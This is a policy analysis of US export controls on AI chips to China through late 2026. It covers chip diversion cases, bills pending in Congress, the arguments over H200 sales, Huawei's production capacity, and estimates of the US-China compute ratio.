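Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. The meeting brought no visible relief on chips. BIS kept the rule and tightened its blacklist the following week. Reuters' account of the controls on 26 November lists no concession to China, so the chip rules were the same at the start of December as before the meeting.

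### Diversion and the Megaspeed inquiry

Some Chinese buyers got restricted chips without a licence. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over the diversion of about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, the scheme was worth about as much as the licensed Hopper chips that NVIDIA sold to China in the quarter to October 2026.

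Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out NVIDIA chips, is the case that changed the politics. US authorities have been investigating for more than two years whether it diverted chips to China, and the Justice Department's inquiry is criminal. NVIDIA stopped selling to it in June 2025. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on the US trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of early December no court had found that it diverted any chips.

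Much of its business may also have been legal at the time. Until November 2026, a Singapore company that was not Chinese-owned could buy advanced chips without a licence, and renting them to Chinese customers was either legal or legally unclear. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they are not allowed to import. His claim doesn't show whether they smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which may have been legal.

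In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials link to Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he testified behind closed doors to leaders of two House committees. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) cites Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted but did not specifically say that they were NVIDIA's.

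Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee more directly that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he maintained that NVIDIA did not sell restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

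Both statements can be true and still leave NVIDIA exposed to legal risk. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that export law treats wilful avoidance of knowledge as knowledge, so investigators will want to know what NVIDIA chose not to ask as well as what Huang believed. His testimony settles one dispute, since NVIDIA's chief executive no longer denies that its chips are being smuggled, but it adds no information about how many.

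### The bills in Congress

Four bills would take some of these decisions out of the administration's hands. None had become law by 3 December 2026.

- The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips. Reuters adds that sellers would have to report diversion.
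- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power. The House passed it in January 2026 by a large majority, but the Senate had not.

The AI Overwatch Act would change the most, because the January rule is an administrative decision that BIS can replace without Congress's approval. The remote access bill has become less urgent since November, but it would remove the doubt about BIS's powers. NVIDIA has opposed the tracking requirement, although it already has the technology. On 30 November it said it would begin requiring customers to use its tracking software, which weakens its case against the requirement.

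Supporters hope to attach some of these measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass in December. They tried this a year earlier with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, but Congress dropped it from the final text after Huang lobbied against it. BIS then made a similar priority a condition for selling to China in its January rule. The leaders of both parties now say they favour new limits, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which gives Republicans a reason to settle the terms before then. Trump still supports Huang and could resist. Even if he signed the bills, BIS would have to enforce them, and both parties say it has too few experts.

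## What is the case for selling chips that are one generation old, and do its premises hold?

American officials defended the H200 sales as a way to protect the US lead in AI. They argued that selling China older chips would weaken Huawei, help pay for better American chips and keep Chinese developers on American software. Opponents answered that China would build its own chips anyway and use the American ones to catch up in the meantime.

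### The argument for selling

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the best-known version of this argument on CNBC in July 2025, about the H20. He called the chip NVIDIA's "fourth best" and said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The consultant Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, attributes a similar view to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks thought trying to keep an absolute lead would push Chinese industry to replace American hardware and software, and then compete with them abroad.

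The Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler said in January 2026 that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Jensen Huang has made the case most often. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* quotes him telling investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". In December 2026 he compared AI chips to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a world leader. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports his warning that a protected home market would let Huawei develop rival products, set its own standards and then expand abroad.

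Together these statements rest on five premises:

1. A buyer of older chips stays behind, because American companies have newer ones.
2. The sales pay for research into the next American chips.
3. Chinese developers keep using CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, and so remain dependent on American technology.
4. A ban would hand Huawei a market without American competitors.
5. China's armed forces gain little from an older chip.

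The argument is strongest when applied over several product cycles. Every H200 that a Chinese company buys instead of a Huawei chip moves revenue from Huawei to NVIDIA. If both firms spend that revenue on research, NVIDIA's lead grows, which could justify giving China more computing power today. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It therefore opposes the 25% charge on the sales, which takes money that NVIDIA could spend on research.

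Some arguments for selling the chips conflict with each other. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* lists two common ones: that the sales are safe because American companies have much better chips, and that the controls have failed because Chinese chips are already as good. If Chinese chips were that good, few companies would want an H200, and NVIDIA could hardly make anyone dependent on it.

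Whether China stays behind depends on how many chips it gets as well as how old they are. The military gain depends mainly on frontier models. The claims about revenue, software and Huawei can be checked against what happened in 2025 and 2026.

### The argument against any sales

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026: "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He expects China to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, but he thinks this will take many years and that American sales would give China "a big boost during that time". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in restricting sales, as Huang does in selling chips.

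Jake Sullivan reacted similarly to the H200 decision in December 2025. He said that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it for them. In Sullivan's view, that shortage was the American advantage, and making China dependent on a steady supply of American chips would give up that advantage.

The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* predicts that Chinese AI companies would almost certainly end their dependence on NVIDIA once domestic chips caught up. Estimates of how far Chinese chipmaking lags range from five to fifteen years, and H200s would let those companies compete in the meantime.

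A reply to Triolo published by the Asia Society argues that selling H200s to China would help Chinese companies compete abroad, the reverse of Huang's warning about foreign markets. If Chinese companies can use H200s at home, Huawei has more chips left to export. The companies could also serve more customers abroad, which they currently struggle to do. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, for example, had to cut daily new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their earlier number because its servers were overloaded.

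The two sides also differ about what kind of product a chip is. Huang and ITIF mostly discuss the chip industry, while Amodei and Sullivan mostly discuss AI. In 1976, a Pentagon task force held that selling a finished product gives up little lead time. That is true of an H200 if the worry is Chinese chipmaking. But AI companies use chips to make their own product, so the same sale gives up lead time in AI models.

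### What the sales pay for

Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of NVIDIA's revenue, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, equal to about 2.5% of the previous quarter's revenue, which Fortune reported in August 2026 as $96.2 billion.

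Most of NVIDIA's remaining business in China needs no special licence. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* quotes Colette Kress as saying in November 2026 that China still accounted for about 10% of sales, from products for gaming, cars and workstations.

The licensed sales could have been larger. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld permission to import them. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, or a little under 5% of a year's revenue at NVIDIA's recent pace.

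In the fiscal year to January 2025, NVIDIA spent $12.9 billion on research and development, about 10% of its revenue. At that rate, about $240 million of the $2.4 billion would go to research. NVIDIA spent more than twice its research budget on buying back its own shares that year, so a lack of money probably wasn't limiting its research.

NVIDIA can also sell most of its chips outside China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress disagreed, saying customers were already waiting for so many advanced chips that the rule would not reduce total revenue. An executive has reason to reassure investors, but her statement also weakens her own company's case for selling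 to China, because if another customer will buy the chip, a sale to China adds only the difference in price.

The revenue premise was therefore weak in 2026. It would strengthen if the worldwide shortage of AI chips ended and NVIDIA had to look for buyers. Huang's $50 billion figure for the Chinese AI market gives an idea of what would then be at stake.

### How closely CUDA ties developers to NVIDIA

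CUDA is the software that lets programmers run general calculations on NVIDIA's chips. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for each step, and NVIDIA has spent almost 20 years tuning those routines. Huawei's equivalent is called CANN. ITIF points out that CANN was built around Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, and that developers who have made a costly switch may not want to switch back.

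How much work it takes to move to Huawei chips depends on what the developer is doing. Any suitable chip can read a finished model's weights, but someone first has to write the routines that run the model on a Huawei chip. Everyone else can then use those routines. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times reports that a free software project already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several of Huawei's Ascend systems.

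Training is harder to move to another chip because leading developers write their own routines to fit a particular chip's memory and connections, and they have to rewrite these for a different one. They must also make sure that thousands of chips run for weeks without errors that spoil the model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips, although Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei's own staff reported training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips that year, but few customers know the chips as well as they do.

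By late 2026, Chinese companies had moved part of their work to domestic chips. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. It also reports that leading Chinese developers still trained on NVIDIA's chips and used domestic ones mostly for inference. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect, but it fits earlier claims by US officials.

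Chinese firms also buy NVIDIA's weaker products when they can't get the better ones. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That total is almost 15 times one quarter's licensed Hopper sales. The orders show that the companies still want chips that run CUDA, four years after the first controls.

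So the dependence is real, particularly in training, but it is less clear what the United States gets from it. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared NVIDIA's approach to that of a drug dealer who gains power over customers once they are hooked. But a cut-off would only slow a Chinese company's growth, since the chips it already has would keep working. The United States has also cut off Chinese buyers three times since 2022, which gives them good reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one.

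### Beijing's limits on purchases

The Chinese government has done the most to weaken the dependence argument. After Trump allowed sales of the H20 again in the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator told companies to stop buying it, citing security concerns. Triolo thinks American officials contributed to this by talking on television about getting China addicted to American technology.

Beijing treated the H200 less strictly. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, according to a report in The Information that CNA cites. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The government wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November.

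The companies themselves would evidently buy more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

CFR wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing got an offer of better chips, but a year later it was still keeping most of them out. It may be holding out for Blackwell, but protecting Huawei now seems the more likely motive. The government allows foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but reserves inference for domestic suppliers.

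If Beijing expects H200s to hurt Huawei, it apparently agrees with ITIF that American sales would take business from Chinese chipmakers. But Beijing can also stop those sales, so ending the American ban does not by itself expose Huawei to competition. Any benefit from selling older chips is limited by how many Beijing lets in, and it can choose that number to suit its own industry.

### How many chips Huawei can make

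In December 2025, the White House was weighing options that ranged from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Officials settled on the H200 partly because they concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Six months earlier, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. For both to be right, Huawei would have to increase its output at least tenfold within a year.

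| Estimate of Huawei's AI chip output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | 600,000 (910C only) |
| CFR, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| CFR, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| US officials, December 2025 | none given | "a few million" |

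The 800,000 figure is an assumption. CFR doubled the highest public estimate to show that its conclusion would hold even at that level. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million pieces of silicon in 2025, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit it to 300,000 finished chips at most. Some of the silicon also came from outside China. TSMC made nearly three million pieces for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. That would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which need two pieces each. Early Ascend output may therefore overstate what SMIC can make by itself.

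The dispute matters less when Huawei is compared with NVIDIA. Huang put NVIDIA's 2025 output at four to five million AI chips, and press reports put Blackwell's share at about 80%. Weighting the chips by TPP, using the figures for the 910C, H200 and B200, puts Huawei's output at about 2% of NVIDIA's if Huawei made 200,000 chips and 7% if it made 800,000. CFR estimates about 5% for the high case, falling to 2% in 2027, and concludes that Huawei is "falling further behind".

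No one has published a reliable count for 2026, but some evidence suggests that "a few million" was too high. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 super-nodes, large systems of linked Ascend 910C chips. If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's standard system does, they contain about 400,000 in total, though Huawei also sells the chips in smaller servers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company did not have enough capacity even for demand in China. Strong demand could cause a shortage even if output were high, so his statement doesn't establish how many chips Huawei makes.

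Huawei's chips are improving faster than CFR expected. In 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960, its first chip to beat the H200, in late 2027, but it now promises the chip for the first quarter of that year. The TPP figures below are calculated from the speeds Huawei has announced.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
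| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 (planned) | 32,000 | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 56,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 (planned) | 112,000 | 38.4 TB/s |

Huawei's 960DT and NVIDIA's H200 are about equal in dense 8-bit speed, and the 960DT has twice the memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware describes the 960DT as only half as fast at 8 bits, but its comparison uses the H200's sparse speed. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed a little over three years after NVIDIA began selling that chip.

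The table also supports CFR's main point. The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, which CFR takes as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble. Huawei may also have given up some speed for more bandwidth and for the short number formats that newer models use. Huawei's chip planned for 2029 would still have a lower TPP than NVIDIA's Rubin, which reached customers in 2026. These plans are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes.

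China's worst bottleneck is chip manufacturing. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The Asia Society reply cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and produces about a third as many usable chips per wafer.

More American chips in the market will not reduce the output of a factory that can already sell everything it makes. In 2026, H200s would mostly have gone to Chinese companies that could get no chip at all. They would still have affected Huawei's prices. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because components were scarce. A large supply of H200s would have made such an increase harder, leaving Huawei with less money for research and its suppliers. This is probably the best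 surviving argument for the sales, but nobody has estimated how much profit Huawei would lose or how many H200s it would take to hold down its prices.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that depriving China of American chips will make it better at producing its own. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" in response to the controls, and Tech Policy Press argues that the controls convinced Chinese firms they had to become self-sufficient. Chinese chipmaking has advanced since the 2022 controls, but not necessarily because of them.

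China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. Huawei announced its first Ascend processor in 2018, when Chinese companies could buy any NVIDIA chip. The analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had been shipping a simple 7-nanometre chip since 2021. This suggests that the Chinese government would have backed a rival to NVIDIA even without export controls.

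American pressure on Huawei began well before the export controls of October 2022, though years after China had decided to build up its chip industry. The first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making its chips in 2020. Brookings attributes Huawei's 2023 smartphone, which had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, to the company's response to that embargo.

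Companies' purchases changed after 2022, although the government's aims were older. Huang said in May 2025 that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and an analyst at the research firm Hutong puts it at 55% for the whole of 2025. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese makers to have 86% by 2030, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. In October 2026 Xu claimed that Ascend chips already outsold NVIDIA's in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Even if he is right, the sales would be weak evidence of what customers prefer, because both governments were restricting NVIDIA's chips.

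The controls probably did little to create China's ambition to make its own chips, but much more to give Huawei customers. Those customers matter because developers who use a chip every day find its faults and write software for it.

Researchers could estimate the effect more precisely by comparing AI chips with chips that the United States never restricted, such as the simple ones in cars and household appliances:

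effect of the controls ≈ (change in growth of Chinese AI chip output after 2022) − (change in growth of Chinese output of unrestricted chips after 2022)

If Beijing's industrial policy explains the whole advance, output of both kinds should have sped up by about the same amount, and the result should be near zero. The worldwide AI boom would distort this comparison because it raised demand for AI chips. The short H20 ban of 2025 offers another test. If bans drive Chinese companies to Huawei, its orders should have jumped during the ban and slowed afterwards. But Huawei does not publish monthly orders. Beijing also began discouraging H20 purchases soon after the ban ended, so orders after the ban may not be a fair test.

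Any estimate also has to separate the effect of the ban on chips, which increases demand for Huawei's products, from that of the ban on chipmaking machines, which limits how many it can supply. In 2026 SMIC's factories were full, so supply limited Huawei's sales more than demand did. If China got better machines, the extra demand from the chip ban would help Huawei much more.

### What the controls cost

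ITIF wants to sell chips to China, but ITIF (2025) also praises the Biden administration for persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their most advanced chipmaking equipment, which it considers a far more effective way to slow China. Of the positions in favour of selling, this one fits the evidence on Huawei best, because Huawei's chip shortage comes largely from its lack of good chipmaking machines. ITIF made a weaker argument in late 2025, when it wrote that China had a surplus of computing power and didn't need the H200. By November 2026, Tencent was warning that a lack of computing power could delay its next model.

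Triolo wants to loosen both kinds of control. He argues that restrictions on equipment have cost American toolmakers sales and turned every restricted Chinese factory into a testing ground for their Chinese competitors. He cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that the controls impose significant costs on the American firms that produce the restricted technologies.

The largest item Triolo lists is China's retaliation. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and of magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. He blames the chip controls for this. The tariffs that Trump announced two days earlier are a more obvious trigger, though years of technology restrictions may have led China to prepare the measure. Either way, the episode shows that China can now do serious harm in return, which neither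 Lutnick nor Sullivan takes into account.

Triolo proposes a sliding scale in which officials regularly update the definition of "advanced" with the help of industry experts. He suggests setting the threshold at Rubin, or at the Feynman chips that NVIDIA plans for 2028, which would allow Blackwell sales to China. He also complains that the government never weighed the costs and benefits of the October 2022 controls, as GAO had about the controls on chipmaking equipment 20 years earlier. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal, because he does not estimate how much computing power China would gain from Blackwell chips or how much business Huawei would lose.

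## How much computing power does a one-generation lag hold back?

The effect of letting China buy the H200 or, as Triolo suggests, Blackwell chips depends on how much less computing power China ends up with. That shortfall is easy to calculate for a single chip. For a data centre it depends on the chips' workload, and for a whole country it depends on estimates that differ by a factor of five.

### One chip

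If the performance of new chips doubles every d months, a buyer who is T months behind has chips that are worse by a factor of

2^(T ÷ d).

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, cite reports that the Trump administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". With the doubling time of 1.43 years (about 17 months) that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, an 18-month lag costs the buyer a factor of about 2.1. Other measures of progress give different answers:

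| Measure of progress | Doubling time | Factor after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, all NVIDIA data-centre chips | 1.43 years | 2.1 |
| 16-bit speed, NVIDIA's best chip of each year | 1.32 years | 2.2 |
| 16-bit speed, Epoch AI's wider set of chips | 2.3 years | 1.6 |
| "Huang's law" | 0.8 years | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth, all NVIDIA data-centre chips | 3.4 years | 1.4 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds slower growth partly because it includes many less common chips. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, compares each chip's highest speed at any bit length, so it counts the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers as progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law is a poor guide to the future because numbers can't keep getting shorter.

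The formula describes an average, but performance rises in steps as new chips are released. The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H200, and Rubin is about four times as fast as the H200 at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between the H200 and the best American chip of 2025, the B300, at 3.54 times. That figure depends on the B300's unusually high speed at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the B300's TPP is only 36,000, which is 2.3 times the H200's.

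### Six times better, or 32%?

Published comparisons differ on whether the H200 is far better or only a little better than what China already had, because they use different baseline chips. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, called it more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. That chip was the H20, and the H200's TPP is 6.7 times as high. Phillips-Robins and Tan compare the H200 with Huawei's Ascend 910C and find that it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth.

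Both figures are correct, but the useful comparison is with the chip the buyer would otherwise get. A company that could get as many 910Cs as it wanted would get about a third more computing power per chip from the H200, while one that Huawei can't supply would gain much more, especially if it can't get H20s either. The sixfold gain over the H20 applies only to arithmetic-heavy work such as training. When running a model for a single user, the H200 is only 20% faster than the H20.

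The 32% probably understates the H200's advantage over the 910C in practice. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 also has more mature software, better networking in large clusters and more performance per watt, but that the gap narrows when engineers tune their programs closely to Chinese hardware.

### A data centre of older chips

A Chinese company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. It would need about 227,000 H200s to match the TPP of 100,000 B200s. The H200s, at 700 watts each, would draw 159 megawatts, about 1.6 times the 100 megawatts that the B200s would draw at 1,000 watts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $41 million a year. That is less than 1% of the price of the H200s, which would be almost $7 billion at $30,000 each.

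The price of the chips is a bigger disadvantage than the electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, at launch prices, a dollar buys 2.57 times as much TPP in a B300 as in an H200 (about 1.7 times at 8 bits) and 5.16 times as much as in an H20. Permission to buy the H200 thus doubled the TPP a Chinese company could get per dollar, compared with a nearly sevenfold gain per chip. These prices are rough because NVIDIA seldom publishes any and large customers negotiate their own.

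TPP also leaves out memory, where the older chips compare better. The 227,000 H200s have about 40% more total memory bandwidth than the 100,000 B200s. To match only the B200s' bandwidth, the company would need 160,000 H200s, which would draw just 12% more power than the B200s.

The H200 does much worse than the B200 on models that use 4-bit floating-point numbers (the binary counterpart of scientific notation). It lacks circuits for this format, which NVIDIA first included in its Blackwell line, so it has to run these models at 8 bits or more. At 8 bits, an H200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second, while a B200 performs about 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. Matching 100,000 B200s on these models would take about 455,000 H200s. TPP understates this difference because it multiplies speed by bit length.

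A larger cluster also has more connections that can slow it down. If the 227,000 H200s lost an extra tenth of their time waiting for data from each other, the company would need 252,000. The loss is probably greater with Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that NVIDIA's links between chips are over ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has since developed its own links, but they have less than half the bandwidth of NVIDIA's, and common AI software doesn't support them as well.

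Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910Cs, which together have about 1.6 times the TPP of NVIDIA's 72-chip Blackwell rack. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says the system can rival NVIDIA's on some measures but, at $8 million, is too expensive for smaller Chinese developers. It also uses more than five times as many chips, and China can't make enough of them.

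A company with enough H200s could still train a frontier model. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use them. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (December 2025), the Institute for Progress expected them to remain usable for frontier training throughout 2026. Using older chips makes each unit of computing power more expensive, but only a limit on the number of chips restricts the total.

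### What imports do to the national ratio

The compute ratio is total US compute divided by total Chinese compute:

R = U ÷ C.

If China imports q more units, the ratio falls to

U ÷ (C + q).

Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of US to Chinese computing power at between 9 and 12 in April 2026. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed, so an H200 counts as one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also from April 2026, put the Chinese total at about 2.7 million. At a ratio of 10, the United States would have about 27 million.

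The 50% cap limits China's chip imports to half of what American customers have bought. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy 850,000 H200s, assuming that NVIDIA had sold two million and that 85% had gone to American customers. Including AMD's MI325X would raise the limit to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. BIS later approved about 879,000 chips, close to that limit.

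| Imports (H100-equivalents) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 80,000 (rough estimate of one quarter's sales, to October 2026) | 9.7 |
| 890,000 (CNAS, the H200 and MI325X up to the cap) | 7.5 |
| 2.3 million (CNAS, every eligible chip up to the cap) | 5.4 |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario for 2026) | 4.7 |

The largest scenario was never likely under the cap, but McGuire wrote before BIS published it. He thought three million was possible because it roughly matched China's share of NVIDIA's revenue before the controls.

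If the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the US total also falls, and the ratio becomes (U − q) ÷ (C + q). With 890,000 chips, the ratio is 7.3 instead of 7.5. US computing power would fall by about 3% while China's grew by a third, so nearly all of the change in the ratio comes from China's gain.

A single round of sales also matters less as time passes. CNAS estimates that US compute has historically grown about threefold a year. If the US total tripled and China's own supply doubled, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise from 10 to 15 within a year. With an extra 890,000 chips in China, it would still rise to about 13. CNAS accepts that such growth would reduce but not eliminate the harm, and worries more about what would happen if the government later applied the same rule to Blackwell chips.

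### Counting China's chips

The 2.7 million in this example could be far off, since ChinaTalk's own 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based instead on how much computing Chinese users need. The result was 2.8 million, but the second author already knew the first result and admitted to a good deal of guessing, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

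Chinese official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second) in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100 chips running at full speed. An Institute for Progress study from October 2026 put the total at 4.6 million, growing to 8.8 million in 2027. That study included rented and smuggled chips, which the official figure may leave out. Some of the difference also comes from growth over the 16 months between the two figures.

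Estimates of the American lead vary just as widely. Tao cites Epoch AI figures that gave the United States about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. Tao also cites the RAND research institute as saying that the lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million.

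| Estimate | What it counts | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips | End of 2025 | about 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tao | Share of world AI compute | 2025 | about 5 to 1 |
| RAND, cited by Tao | High-performance clusters | 2025 | up to 10 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Total compute | April 2026 | 9 to 12 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute for training | October 2026 | about 16 to 1 |

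The CSIS figure is the least useful here because it counts an H20 and a B300 as equal. The other figures suggest the lead grew between 2025 and late 2026, but they measure different things, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The lower number comes from indictments and press investigations. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute at the time. Trade statistics also hint at smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

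Rented chips raise a different problem, because a chip in Malaysia may be owned by a Singapore company and used by a Chinese one. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22%, according to Mint. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the rented share at about 30%, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at roughly a fifth, after an estimate of more than a third in April. But rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

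If the November 2026 rule ended all such rentals, a ratio of 10 would rise to 13.2 with a rented share of 24%, or to 14.3 with a share of 30%. The dispute over the share therefore matters less than how well BIS enforces the rule. ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10% of China's rented compute the rule stops, the growth of China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Its headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore implies that the rule stops roughly half of the rented compute.

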